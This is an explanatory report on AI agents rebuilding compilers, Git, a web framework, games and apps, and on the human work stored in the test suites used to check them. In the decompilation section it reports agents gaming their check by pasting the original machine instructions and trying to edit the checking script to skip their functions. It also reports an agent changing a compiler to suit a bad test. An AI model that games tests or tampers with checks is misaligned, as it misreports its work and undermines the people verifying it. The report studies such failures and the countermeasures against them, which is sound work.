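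The first two examples are fairly weak evidence for this, since a programmer in a hurry might make the same choices without thinking about tests. The third is stronger, and an early bug report also supports the claim. On fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, the compiler failed on the "hello world" program from its instructions because it couldn't find two standard header files. It had presumably found them on the machines where the agents ran their tests.

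John Regehr (2026), whose research group builds the compiler-testing tools Csmith and YARPGen, tested this more directly. Both tools generate random C programs. YARPGen can predict what each of its programs should print, while Csmith relies on comparing the output of different compilers. Someone else had already tried both tools on the new compiler, which mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

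Regehr ran YARPGen in a loop, used another tool to shrink each failing program to a few lines, and then asked Codex to fix the bug. One bug involved `-8u`, which means 4,294,967,288 in C but which the compiler could treat as −8. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs turned up no further mistranslations, and neither did about 200,000 programs from Csmith. If these programs are a fair sample of what each tool generates, the compiler very likely mistranslates fewer than 1.5 in 100,000 of either tool's programs.

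The Csmith result is more interesting because Regehr hadn't used Csmith to find any of the 11 bugs. This made it close to a held-out test, though not a completely independent one, since the same group made Csmith and YARPGen. If the compiler had been built from special cases for its original tests, fixing 11 bugs found with YARPGen shouldn't have been enough for it to pass Csmith's tests too. Regehr concludes that the compiler wasn't hopelessly specialised for its original tests, though it easily could have been.

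Lattner and Regehr may both be right, because they looked at different things. Random valid programs test whether the compiler translates C correctly, and after a few repairs it mostly did. They are a much weaker test of whether it finds header files on an unfamiliar machine or rejects broken code. Regehr also expects more bugs in the parts of C that the two tools never generate.

The repairs depended on human work too. Codex had GCC and LLVM as references, along with test cases from tools that Regehr's group had developed over years. Codex once tried to "fix" the compiler to suit a bad test case, a program whose result the C standard leaves undefined. Regehr noticed and discarded the change.

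### What the tests don't explain

Earlier models also had access to GCC and its torture tests. Carlini had tried the same project with the whole Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real program. Only Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile the Linux kernel. Carlini doesn't say whether the harness stayed the same, so better tests may account for some of the progress. But the existing suites weren't enough on their own.

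The compiler that Opus 4.5 wrote passed the test suites but still failed on real software. The suites must therefore have missed many faults, and Carlini needed programs like SQLite and Linux to find them.

Human compiler writers rely on the same kinds of checks. GCC's developers wrote their test suite because they needed it, and Regehr's tools have found many hundreds of bugs in compilers that people wrote. LLVM's developers had Csmith while their C compiler, Clang, was still young. It would be odd to deny GCC's developers credit for writing it because they used tests. The difference is who understands the resulting compiler. The 11 bugs Regehr found in the agents' compiler were mostly mistakes someone might make when implementing C without reading the standard carefully, and he doesn't think he ever found one like them in GCC.

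Even so, Regehr thinks many programmers couldn't write a compiler this capable in six months. Lattner praises the way its parts fit together and compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, though he sees nothing new in its design. Steve Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out in a comment quoted by InfoQ that GCC fully worked in 1987 for the C of that time, and that the later years went into keeping up with new languages, machines and optimisations. It is therefore unfair to compare the agents' two weeks with GCC's 37 years of development, as some admirers have.

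### Later compilers

Other people soon used the same approach, including the makers of Grit, a version-control tool. Later AI-written compilers had different goals from Carlini's, so they don't show how much of the harness a newer model could do without, but they do give some further evidence on whether agents write code that works only on the tests. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) examined Axon, a compiler written entirely by a coding agent under a developer's supervision. During development, Axon was validated only on a small set of programs called the Livermore benchmarks, so the agent could easily have written a compiler that worked on little else. Rinard looked for signs of this and found none.

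*TinyMonOS*, the AI-written operating system from November 2026, came with its own AI-written compiler, but its agents used GCC at first. They rewrote the system's kernel in a simplified form of C and compiled it with GCC, so that they could test each rewrite before using the new compiler. They also compared their new linker's output, byte for byte, with an existing tool's.

Once the old tools were gone, the agents switched to a check that needs no reference implementation. The new compiler compiles its own source code, the resulting compiler compiles the same source again, and the two results must be identical. This is a demanding test of consistency, but it can't replace GCC entirely, because the results will still match if the compiler mistranslates a language feature that its own source code never uses.

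## What did other agent-built projects check their work against?

Carlini's agents had almost every kind of check: several test suites, another compiler, and large programs to compile. Most agent-built projects have only one or two of these. Six other projects described in 2026 checked their work against sources ranging from another program's entire test suite to little more than written descriptions of how a commercial product behaves.

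These projects aren't a fair sample, because people publicise successes more than failures. The people who ran them wrote most of the accounts, and some work for companies that hope to use the result.

### Git's own tests

Git, which most programmers use, records the history of changes to a set of files. It consists of many small commands that call one another, so another program that needs Git often has to start it as a separate process. In *Grit*, Chacon (2026) says he had wanted for 15 years to rewrite Git as a library, which is code that other programs can call directly. He got an idea for how to do it from reading about Carlini's compiler.

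Grit, a new implementation of Git in Rust, was checked against the tests that Git's developers had already written, more than 42,000 of them in over 1,400 scripts. Chacon started the project and had agents "keep pounding away at it until all the tests pass". The work took a few months, on and off, and used a few billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Grit passes more than 99% of the suite.

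The choice of oracle affected what the agents built. Git's tests run Git's commands, so they can't test a library by itself. Chacon therefore wanted a second program, built on the library, that behaves like Git and can run the suite. GitButler's *Grit*, the project's README, calls this program `grit-git`. But the install script installs a different program, `grit`, which has fewer commands and plainer output. Both use the same library, so passing Git's tests is some evidence that `grit` works too, although the tests were not designed for its commands. The tests also don't check whether programmers will find the library convenient, which was the point of the project. Chacon admits that the library's interface "isn't super clean".

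The agents that built Grit could check their work against Git's source code as well as the tests. An earlier README, preserved in Ruby Toolbox's *Grit*, lists a snapshot of that code among the materials they received. When a test failed, an agent could look up how Git handles that case. Grit is "from scratch" in that its code is new, but its agents didn't have to infer Git's behaviour from test results.

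Grit also skips tests that Chacon decided didn't matter, including those for email, translation into other languages, importing from the older systems Perforce and Subversion, and some of the indexes that speed up large projects. Skipping them is sensible for a library, but it makes the claim in the post's subtitle that Grit passes "the entire C Git test suite" a little too strong.

The same post warns that "while Grit passes the tests, it's not tested". Nobody had used it for real work, and it might corrupt a user's files. It was also slow, in some cases "exponentially" so, but it still passed, so Git's suite evidently doesn't catch a lot of slowness. The README adds that Grit may be "completely broken in ways that are not exercised in the test suite". GitButler plans to get every test passing first, then improve the speed and interface, rerunning the suite to catch regressions.

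### Part of a rival's test suite

Next.js is a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare, which hosts websites, had used OpenNext to run Next.js sites on its machines. In February 2026, Cloudflare released vinext, which offers the same programming interface as Next.js but uses a different build tool, Vite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* repeats Cloudflare's claim that one engineer rebuilt the framework in a week, for $1,100 in tokens.

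According to InfoQ (2026), the engineer, Steve Faulkner, spent the first few hours defining the architecture with Claude and then went through a list of tasks. For each task, the model wrote the code and its tests, and the code was accepted once the tests passed. The project took more than 800 sessions. In Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, says no human "hands have been on the keyboard". That may be true of the code, but Faulkner must have used the keyboard to work on the architecture and the tasks.

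The number of tests that people wrote is harder to determine. Cloudflare's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* reports over 1,700 Vitest tests and 380 tests that run in a real browser. Some of these came from Next.js's own suite and some from OpenNext's conformance suite. A conformance suite normally checks implementations against a published standard, but here the standard is more or less whatever Next.js does. InfoQ describes all 380 browser tests as coming from Next.js. sysdesign-wiki's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week (vinext)* (2026), a third-party summary, says vinext took over thousands of browser tests, which can't be right if it has only 380.

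The number of human-written tests matters because tests the model wrote can repeat the mistakes in its code. If only a few hundred of the roughly 2,080 tests came from people, the total makes the check look stronger than it was. Still, a few hundred browser tests can cover a lot of a web framework because each one loads real pages.

sysdesign-wiki treats the inherited tests as one of several conditions without which the project would have failed, along with Vite and a model that could keep track of the whole codebase. That's plausible, but nobody has reported trying to build vinext without them.

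Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, points out that Next.js has a licence that lets anyone copy it, so Cloudflare could have taken the code at any time. Cloudflare wanted different code that did the same job, so it needed a way to check that it did. Other owners have noticed how useful tests are for this. In the same month, tldraw suggested moving its tests out of public view, though its founder later called the idea mostly a joke.

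Cloudflare called the first release of vinext experimental and warned that it hadn't yet handled meaningful traffic. Its early measurements were encouraging but came from a single test site, where the files sent to a visitor's browser shrank from 168.9 to 72.9 kilobytes. LogRocket and vinext's own README still described OpenNext as the safer choice for many teams.

### A finished game as the answer key

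Game companies usually publish only the compiled machine code of their games. Decompilation means writing source code that would compile to the same program. In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes spending three months getting agents to decompile "a popular first-person shooter", which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009.

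For the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read but wrong. Agents had invented some logic, left out logic they considered unnecessary, and got data types wrong. They had also replaced simple memory reads with table lookups that were orders of magnitude slower.

The reviewing agent missed much of this, even though it had the original game to compare against. Heumann blames the lack of any definition of "correct". The team had also asked for security fixes and for code that would run on other systems, so a difference from the original wasn't necessarily a mistake. When a worker left a comment justifying a difference, the reviewer tended to accept it. Heumann compares this to prompt injection, in which text that a model reads as data steers it.

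The visible progress was misleading because starting up and loading a map exercise only part of a game, and both can succeed even when that part contains many errors. Compiling is an even weaker check. CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (2026) cites a preprint on decompilation methods, in which the code from methods that relied on compilation alone compiled 99% to 100% of the time but could be run again successfully only 32% to 42% of the time. Feeding back the results of running the code raised the second rate to between 43% and 50%.

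The team then added a much stricter check. As CodeReport Global summarises it, it works roughly like this:

1. An agent writes C++ code for a function in the game.
2. The harness compiles the code with the original compiler and tools.
3. It compares the resulting bytes with the bytes in the original game.
4. Some bytes are addresses, which change when code moves around in memory. For these, the harness checks that both versions refer to the same thing.

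If everything agrees, the function passes.

Comparing bytes doesn't require anyone to choose inputs or write down expected outputs. Two functions that have the same bytes and refer to the same functions and data behave the same way on every input, because the processor acts only on the bytes. Schulte, Ruchti and colleagues note in *Evolving Exact Decompilation* that a match for a whole program reproduces its behaviour, "both intended and unintended". The leap-year function with a special case for 1900 passed all four of its tests, but it would fail a byte comparison with the correct function because the special case adds instructions.

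The check is sound but not complete, in Barr and colleagues' terms, because it rejects some correct functions. Swapping two lines that don't affect each other can change the order of the instructions, and the function then fails the check even though it works. An agent can therefore spend a long time on a function that is already correct. The check also rejects every bug fix, so it doesn't suit a team that wants to improve the game. Heumann's team postponed its improvements and concentrated on reproducing the original.

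A less strict method, which CodeReport Global attributes to a commenter on the forum Hacker News, is to run the old and new functions in a simulator and compare their results and how they use memory. The new function can pass with different instructions if it does the same thing. But this is ordinary differential testing, so it can miss differences that appear only on inputs nobody tries.

Even a perfect check of behaviour can't show that an agent has written the readable source code the team wanted. Compilers discard most names and all comments, so many different source files, including some that no person could follow, produce the same bytes. C++ also allows a programmer to write machine instructions directly inside a function, so an agent can copy the original's instructions and get a perfect match without decompiling anything. CodeReport Global reports that agents tried this and also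 tried editing the checking script to skip their functions. The team responded by running the checks on a separate system and verifying that nobody had changed the script.

By October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, the agents had reconstructed 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched byte for byte. For the other 16%, a byte comparison doesn't show which functions are wrong and which behave the same despite the different bytes. Heumann says the game is fully playable and that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens and cost about €1,200 with subscriptions.

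The 80% from the first month counted functions that an agent had written, while the later 83% counts functions that are known to be right, so the small difference between them understates the progress. This is about as close as any of these projects comes to a before-and-after comparison of a weak oracle with a strong one. The comparison isn't clean, because the team also switched between models and went from four agents to 17 (the 17 comes from TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*).

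### When a perfect check isn't enough

*The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* (Lewis, 2026) describes a less successful project that used the same kind of check, on the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2*. Claude quickly raised the share of matched code from about 25% to 58%. Progress then slowed sharply, and after considerable changes to the workflow it stalled again at around 75%, "this time perhaps for good".

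At first, a statistical model ranked the remaining functions by difficulty, using features such as their length, and Claude always tried the easiest one. This worked well until only hard ones were left. Lewis then chose functions that resembled ones already done, so that Claude would have an example to work from. This helped for a while.

Even if the check never accepts a wrong answer, a function that the model almost never gets right can take more attempts than anyone will pay for. The check shows an agent where its bytes differ, but the agent still has to work out how to make them match.

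Lewis wrote in February 2026, and newer models may well do better. In October, TechSpot reported that agents were now finishing several game decompilations that had reached the point where such projects used to stall. But volunteers had already worked on many of these for five or six years. An agent finishing such a project has thousands of the volunteers' completed functions to use as examples, in addition to the check.

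### Learning from better programs

Decompilers are programs that do part of this work automatically. *Kuna* (Basque, 2026) describes a new one, nearly all of it written by a language model. Part of a decompiler's job is to turn the jumps in machine code back into loops and "if" statements. On C programs, Kuna does this perfectly for 44.4% of functions, compared with 45.7% for IDA Pro, the industry standard.

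The model improved Kuna largely by comparing it with IDA Pro. It looked for functions on which Kuna scored worse, then used trial and error to work out how IDA Pro handled them. It also studied two other decompilers, Ghidra and angr.

The benchmark determines which output is better, and IDA Pro's success on a function shows that a better output is possible. IDA Pro isn't an oracle in the way that GCC was for the C compiler, because its output is imperfect more than half the time. A model that only imitated IDA Pro would struggle to outperform it, but one that learns from several decompilers could in principle combine their strengths.

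People developed both the measures of good decompilation and many of the features that the model implemented. Basque notes that researchers developed those measures only in the last few years. The model reimplemented more than 20 features from angr that had taken its developers, including Basque, years to design. Kuna is also a Rust port of Ghidra, and Basque says it wouldn't exist without decades of other people's research.

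### Apps with no inherited tests

ArtCraft is a set of open-source apps that imitate commercial software, including Photoshop, Word, Excel and AutoCAD. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the first 12 apps contained 2.6 million lines of Rust after 12 days of public development. At least 61% of the commits, or recorded changes, named an AI as co-author.

ArtCraft had access to neither Adobe's source code nor an Adobe test suite. According to the README of PhotoCraft, its imitation of Photoshop, the developers worked only from public specifications and observed behaviour. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) found that the project's instructions bar agents that write code from operating the commercial app, and that agents that operate the app may only write descriptions of what it does.

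The purpose is to keep the new code legally independent, but the rule also weakens the check. If the first agent overlooks something or describes it wrongly, the second can't find out by trying it in Photoshop. (These were the instructions in December, and the earliest code may predate them.)

*Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a tool for modernising old programs. Claude extracts rules from the old code, and a person approves a plan. The tool then runs the old and new programs on identical inputs, allowing for small rounding differences, and plants faults to see whether the tests detect them. It can give a verdict of "PROVEN", which is too strong a word for agreement on a finite number of inputs. Still, the tool checks the new program directly against the old one, which PhotoCraft's coding agents aren't allowed to do.

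Malo and colleagues counted 30,928 test functions in ArtCraft, or about 2,600 per app. Agents presumably wrote most of them, since the apps were less than two weeks old and agents wrote most of the early code. The total isn't far below Git's 42,000, but ArtCraft's tests can only reflect what its agents and contributors believed about someone else's product, whereas Git's reflect what its own developers decided it should do.

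ArtCraft's own roadmaps labelled nine of the 12 apps as alpha versions and three as pre-alpha, and rated the median app 50% ready for real work.

People outside the project then did much of the checking. In those first 12 days, 2,075 of them filed reports of bugs and other issues. Rupture Brief Tech describes a December 2026 study by Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch, who followed 13 of the apps until mid-November. Agents wrote almost all of the initial code, and then outside contributors took over most of the work. Between 30% and 40% of all commits and proposed changes were bug fixes, up to twice the share that popular projects from before AI coding had early on.

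Sobania and Briesch take this as a sign that agent-written code needs more repair. They may be right, but there are other possible reasons. News coverage brought many contributors within days, and more users find more bugs. People can also report any difference between an imitation of Photoshop and the original as a bug, whereas a new kind of program has no such standard. The study identified fixes from their wording and their links to bug reports, and it counted every commit in a bug-fixing change as a fix. It also couldn't determine whether people or agents made the fixes, because many agents leave no trace in the record.

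None of the six projects was a controlled experiment. They differ in size, date, model and human effort as well as in their oracles, so the table below can't isolate the effect of the oracle.

| Project | Specification | Tests | Reference implementation | Human role | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chacon's Grit | Git's existing behaviour | Git's 42,000 tests, minus skipped parts | Git, including its source code | Chose the design and which tests to skip | Passes over 99% of tests; no real use at release |
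| Cloudflare's vinext | Next.js's programming interface | About 2,080, some from Next.js and OpenNext | Next.js | Set the architecture and tasks | Experimental at release |
| Heumann's shooter | The team's instructions | Byte comparison | The compiled game | Wrote instructions; designed and protected the check | 99% of functions present, 83% matching |
| Lewis's *Snowboard Kids 2* | The game's existing behaviour | Byte comparison | The compiled game | Changed the workflow and the order of functions | Stalled at about 75% matched |
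| Basque's Kuna | Measures of good decompilation | Benchmark scores | IDA Pro, Ghidra and angr, all imperfect | Directed the project; helped design angr | 44.4% perfect structuring, against IDA Pro's 45.7% |
| ArtCraft | Public specifications and observed behaviour | The project's own, 30,928 after 12 days | Commercial apps, off limits to PhotoCraft's coding agents | Chose the targets and rules; outsiders reported bugs and contributed code | Median app 50% ready after 12 days |

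## How much human work is stored in the tests?

Git's developers wrote the 42,000 tests behind Grit long before any agent ran them. Open-source developers rarely log their hours, so nobody knows exactly how much work those tests took. The size of the suite, studies of how programmers spend their time, and the budgets of people who have paid for tests allow a rough estimate.

### Five large collections of tests

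Several well-known programs and standards have suites of around 50,000 tests. The GCC figures below come from a GCC developer's 2016 post on Red Hat's website, the Git figures from Chacon, and the SQLite figures from SQLite's description of its testing. The last two are conformance suites. *Test262* is a page by TC39, the committee that standardises JavaScript, and *WPT* (Sender, 2024) is a history of the test suite that browser makers share.

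| Suite | Size | Year of count | Work began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCC | Over 50,000 tests, up to two million lines | 2016 | 1987 (GCC itself) |
| Git | Over 42,000 tests in more than 1,400 scripts | 2026 | 2005 (Git itself) |
| SQLite, public tests | 51,445 test cases | 2023 | 2000 (SQLite itself) |
| SQLite, proprietary tests (TH3) | 50,362 test cases | 2023 | By 2010 |
| test262, for JavaScript | Over 50,000 files | 2025 | 2010 |
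| web-platform-tests, for browsers | 56,552 tests | 2024 | 2010, with some material from the late 1990s |

These totals aren't directly comparable because the projects count different things. A test262 file contains one or more test cases, while a test in web-platform-tests averages about 32 subtests. SQLite runs many of its TH3 cases repeatedly with different settings, so its 50,362 cases become 2.4 million tests in a full run and 248.5 million in the longer run before a release.

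The GCC figure covers the whole suite. The torture tests, which Carlini's compiler mostly passed, are only one part of it. The suite must be larger now than in 2016, because GCC's developers add one or more tests with almost every change.

test262 shows how such a suite grows. According to Ecma International's *ECMAScript Test Suite* (2016), Google and Microsoft each donated tests they had already written, and work began in earnest in the summer of 2010. The suite had over 23,700 files by September 2016. Thompson (2019), in *Test262 Helps Advance JavaScript Proposals to Standardization*, counted 36,103 tests, and TC39 gives more than 50,000 files for May 2025. That is about 3,000 new files a year since 2016. Part of the reason is a rule that a new feature can't enter the language until somebody has written tests for it.

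### Why lines and counts mislead

SQLite has about 155,800 lines of code and 92 million lines of tests, or 590 times as many. avi.im's *SQLite Slaps* reports that three people maintain it and accept no outside contributions. Three people working 1,800 hours a year would each have had to write about 740 lines an hour to produce that many lines of tests between 2000 and 2023.

People didn't write all of these lines by hand. TH3 accounts for only about 1.06 million of them. Most of the others are probably in a third set of tests, which uses 7.2 million queries to compare SQLite's results with those of four other databases. Its 1.12 gigabytes of data almost certainly came from programs that generate queries.

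Counting tests has the same problem as counting lines. Ladybird (2025), a new browser project's monthly report, describes a web-platform-tests update that added 100,751 subtests, mostly by importing the tests for a new version of WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in browsers. At 15 minutes per subtest, that update would represent 14 years of full-time work.

Publishing the counts can also make them less meaningful. When browser makers planned a public page of test results in 2017, some worried that companies would contribute many shallow tests that their own browsers already passed. Sender, whose company Bocoup worked on the suite, suggested measuring how well the browsers agreed with one another instead of ranking them.

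### Half of the time, or a quarter?

Programmers often say that testing takes half of development time. Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019), in *Developer Testing in the IDE*, trace this claim to a 1975 book by the computer scientist Fred Brooks. To check it, they recorded what 2,443 developers did in their code editors over two and a half years, a total of 161 years of working time.

The developers guessed that they spent 49% of their time on tests, but the recordings showed an average of 28% per project. The slider for the guess started at 50%, which may have influenced the answers, although the developers had to move it before continuing. In more than half of the projects, the developers never opened a test.

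When the researchers added up all the hours without averaging by project, the share fell to 11%. They distrusted this figure because a small number of very active users contributed most of the data. The share was 26% in a second sample chosen to limit their influence, so about a quarter seems a fair summary.

Brooks's figure may still be right, because it covered all of development, while Beller and colleagues measured only what developers did in their editors. They left out manual testing, tests that ran on other machines, and the work of full-time testers. On the other hand, developers who install a tool that monitors their testing are probably more interested in testing than most.

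Projects with very large suites presumably spend a larger share of their time on tests than the average project. Willison (2025) quotes a 2019 interview in which SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, said that "probably half the time we spend is actually writing new tests". That was his impression, and the developers in the recordings overestimated the share of their time they spent testing by a factor of 1.75. If Hipp overestimated by the same factor, the true share would be about 29%.

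### An estimate for Git

If each of Git's 42,000 tests took between 15 minutes and an hour to write, the suite took between 10,500 and 42,000 hours, or about 6 to 23 person-years at 1,800 hours a year. The time per test is an assumption, so it helps to compare it with figures from people who had some experience of the work.

Hipp's remark gives one rough comparison. If three people had worked on SQLite from 2000 to 2023 and spent half their time on tests, that would be about 62,000 hours. The public tests and TH3 together contain about 102,000 cases, so each case would have taken about 37 minutes. The team may not have had three people throughout, and some of the hours must have gone into other kinds of testing, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

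Better figures come from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards and in 2013 wanted to pay for many new tests. *2013 Open Web Platform Testing Plan* (Langel, 2013) describes a tool that used the text of each standard to estimate how many tests every section needed. The planners subtracted the tests that already existed and calculated the cost of the rest. Langel (2013) wrote in an email that August that they had allowed an hour to write each test and 15 minutes for someone else to review it.

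Langel was replying to Kevin Kershaw, an engineering manager at CableLabs, which does research for cable-television companies. Kershaw's team had allowed eight hours per test. At that rate, Git's suite would have taken 187 person-years. But for some sections of the HTML5 standard, the team had counted only 517 missing tests, while W3C had counted 2,611. Langel suggested that what CableLabs called a test was closer to a whole page of tests.

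The total hours in the two estimates support this explanation. CableLabs expected 517 × 8 = 4,136 hours of work, and W3C expected 2,611 × 1.25 ≈ 3,264 hours. CableLabs' estimate of the time per test was more than six times W3C's, but its total was only 27% higher. Divided among W3C's 2,611 smaller tests, CableLabs' total would be about 95 minutes per test, compared with W3C's estimate of 75.

Applying each of these figures to Git gives the following range:

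| Basis | Time per test | Hours for 42,000 tests | Person-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low assumption | 15 minutes | 10,500 | 6 |
| Hipp's remark about SQLite | 37 minutes | 25,600 | 14 |
| High assumption | 60 minutes | 42,000 | 23 |
| W3C's plan, including review | 75 minutes | 52,500 | 29 |
| CableLabs, converted to W3C's smaller tests | 95 minutes | 66,500 | 37 |

The figures in the last two rows may be too high for Git, since many of its tests are a few lines of script that share setup. They may also be too low, because none of the figures includes later repairs to the tests or tests that developers wrote and then deleted. An estimate of 10 to 40 person-years seems reasonable, whereas Chacon spent a few months on Grit.

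W3C's planners also discussed what tests cost. Berjon (2013) replied to someone who had heard estimates of $100 to $200 per test and $1 million to $2 million for all of HTML5. At $100 to $200 per test, Git's suite would have cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. Berjon admitted not knowing how to estimate such costs, and the person asking already suspected that the HTML5 total didn't fit the number of tests.

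### Why a short test can take a day

The line `assert is_leap_year(1900) == False` takes a few seconds to type, but whoever writes it has to know the rule about centuries. For a complicated standard, learning the rules can take most of the time. Kershaw's eight hours included working out what the standard meant. Smith (2013), who worked at W3C, replied that this would take much less time after a week or two of practice, and recommended giving the work to a few people who could learn the standards properly rather than to a large group of newcomers.

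Writing tests could take even experts a long time. Glazman, who worked on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, called its tests "super-complicated to write" because each part of CSS can interact with many others. The test suite for Selectors, a relatively isolated part, took years to complete.

Someone also has to review the tests, which is the main bottleneck according to Langel's plan. Review is worthwhile because it can catch wrong expected answers like those in the ASOS exercise. But paying more people to write tests may not produce a larger suite if the same few experts have to approve every test.

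### Bug reports and mass rebuilds

The estimate for Git covers writing the tests and, in some rows, reviewing them. It doesn't cover finding out which tests were needed, and users did much of that work.

Under SQLite's rules, a bug doesn't count as fixed until the developers have added tests that would reveal it. They report that this has produced "thousands and thousands" of tests over the years. Each one began with somebody noticing a crash or a wrong answer, and often working out how to reproduce it, which is work that a count of test cases doesn't measure.

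GCC's developers look for bugs in a more organised way. Before each yearly release, the people who make Fedora, a version of Linux, compile all of its software with the unfinished compiler. They compiled 17,741 packages in 2016, up from 5,118 in 2008. When a package fails, they compile it again with the old GCC to rule out failures the new one didn't cause.

A person has to decide whether the compiler or the package is at fault in each remaining case. According to Red Hat's post, this is hard and time-consuming when a package compiles but then fails its own tests, because many packages contain mistakes that were previously harmless. Sometimes it's unclear whether the code is valid C, and the developers may have to ask the standards committee. If the compiler is at fault, they try to reduce the problem to a small separate test, which may be only a few lines long despite all this work.

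Machines did some of this searching too. SQLite's developers run a program that tries hundreds of millions of damaged or nonsensical inputs a day. They have saved the interesting cases from this and similar tools, including every actual bug, and rerun a few thousand of them in the ordinary tests. So some inherited tests are partly the work of machines, although people built the tools and fixed the bugs they found.

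### New work for the agents

When an agent project starts with an existing test suite, someone still has to connect the tests to the agents. Most of Carlini's effort on the C compiler went into this, but it can take much less. In *Building a browser API in one shot*, Lawson (2026) had an agent build part of a browser's programming interface against existing tests and left it to write the code that ran them. Lawson asked for a plan to pass roughly 90% of the tests and a file listing which ones passed, failed or timed out, so that the next agent would know what to work on.

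Lawson's job was easier because other people had already made web tests easy to run. Around 2013, the browser tests were scattered across several systems, and some depended on harnesses that no longer worked. Two people at W3C collected the suites and ran scripts to convert them to a common format. The CSS tests, many of which needed a person to look at the screen, took another two years to bring in. This work barely changed the number of tests, but an agent could have done little with them before it.

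Agents can now write new tests far more cheaply than people can, but cheap tests are only useful if they are right.

### Who pays for tests, and who can use them

Browser developers wrote most of the tests for web standards as paid work. Google also paid Bocoup to run the shared suite automatically, and Microsoft paid Bocoup to convert manual tests. Smaller companies also had a reason to take part. Opera's browser had few users, so many web developers never tried their sites in it, but those sites would still work in Opera if all browsers behaved the same way.

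Igalia's *Sharing SpiderMonkey tests with the world* (2025) makes the general case for open tests. Igalia, which works on browsers, has found that separate products work together much better when a clear standard comes with a thorough test suite that is easy to run, so it encourages browser makers to share the tests they write for themselves. The argument is strong for web standards, because everyone involved wants the same behaviour, but weaker for a company that competes with copies of its own product.

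SQLite's developers have kept some tests private since long before coding agents existed. A later copy of SQLite's 2010 documentation describes the TH3 tests as proprietary. Members of the SQLite Consortium got them free, and others could buy a licence. TH3 then had 30,641 cases, and the developers have added roughly 1,600 a year since.

The policy still lets anyone copy SQLite, because the program and the 51,445 older test cases are in the public domain. But a team of agents rebuilding SQLite from the public material would lack TH3, the most thorough set of tests. TH3 exercises both outcomes of every branch in the core of the program, including code that runs only when something goes wrong.

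Agents gave other owners a new reason to think about publishing their tests, which used to help only competitors who could spend years on a copy. Next.js, the framework that Cloudflare rebuilt, has 308,000 lines of tests, according to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. That is more than four times the length of the entire replacement. The newsletter estimates that the rebuild would have taken years of engineering time before AI.

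Willison (2026) concluded in *tldraw issue* that a comprehensive test suite is now enough to rebuild any open-source library from scratch. As an example of a company responding to this danger, Willison cited a proposal by tldraw, which makes a drawing tool for websites, to hide its tests. Willison soon added a correction because the proposal was a joke. Another proposal, to translate the code into Traditional Chinese to protect it from English-reading agents, was also a joke.

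tldraw's reply to the misunderstanding was serious, though. Moving the tests would make development slower and more complicated, and speed mattered more than ever. The company saw its value in making good decisions about the product, however anyone wrote the code. It also had some legal protection already, since its licence requires payment for commercial use. tldraw still had at least one test file on a public server in April 2026.

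The best-known case of an owner hiding tests from agents didn't happen, and SQLite's tests are private for an older reason. This is weak evidence that owners in general are making their tests private, though owners who never published their tests wouldn't have to announce anything. Hiding tests may not help much if the finished product is available. The team that decompiled a shooter had no tests from the game's makers and checked its work against the game itself.

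### One suite, many projects

It would be unfair to count all the years of work in Git's test suite as work on Grit. Git's developers wrote the tests to protect Git and had already used them that way for two decades. If ten teams rebuilt Git and each included all of that work in its total, they would count the same work ten times.

People reuse tests in the same way. By January 2026, the Ladybird browser was passing 1,991,061 subtests of web-platform-tests (Ladybird, 2026). Developers of other browsers had presumably written nearly all of them. Ladybird had passed 90% of the suite a few months earlier, which is one of Apple's conditions for allowing another browser engine on iPhones. Using inherited tests doesn't make the browser any less its developers' own work, and the same is true of software that agents build.

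Even free tests take some work to reuse. According to W3C's plan, most of the tests for an older version of CSS could be used for the next one, but someone would first have to review and label more than 10,000 of them. That is still much less work than writing them again. Reuse also depends on somebody having written a suite for the right kind of program. Agents rebuilding Git or a browser can start with tens of thousands of tests, but the agents that imitated Photoshop had no such suite.

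## What happens when agents cannot see the tests?

The agents that rebuilt Git as Grit could run Git's tests throughout. No second team worked without the tests, so Grit can't show how much they helped. A better comparison would give the same agents the same task with and without tests. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) made this comparison with a much smaller program.

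### One table, eighteen times

The three researchers, all at Microsoft, chose a table from Fluent UI, the company's collection of interface parts for products such as Teams. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move around with the keyboard. The original is about 5,800 lines of code for React, a framework for building web pages. The agents had to rebuild it for another framework, Angular, as a library that other programmers could use in their own pages. The agents could read the original source code, which served as the specification and as a working version to compare against.

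The researchers used GitHub's Copilot CLI with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model did the task three times under each of three sets of instructions:

- **No tests:** the agent had to verify its work in whatever way it chose.
- **Tests with a warning:** the agent could run 222 browser tests at any time, but only "as a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests without the warning:** the agent could run the same tests under looser instructions, which told it to stop when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

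The 222 tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's, and the original passes all of them. An agent that ran the tests saw each one's name and whether it passed, but never its code.

| Tests passed, out of 222 | No tests | Tests with a warning | Tests without the warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 222, 222 |
| GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 221, 222, 161 | 222, 221, 221 |

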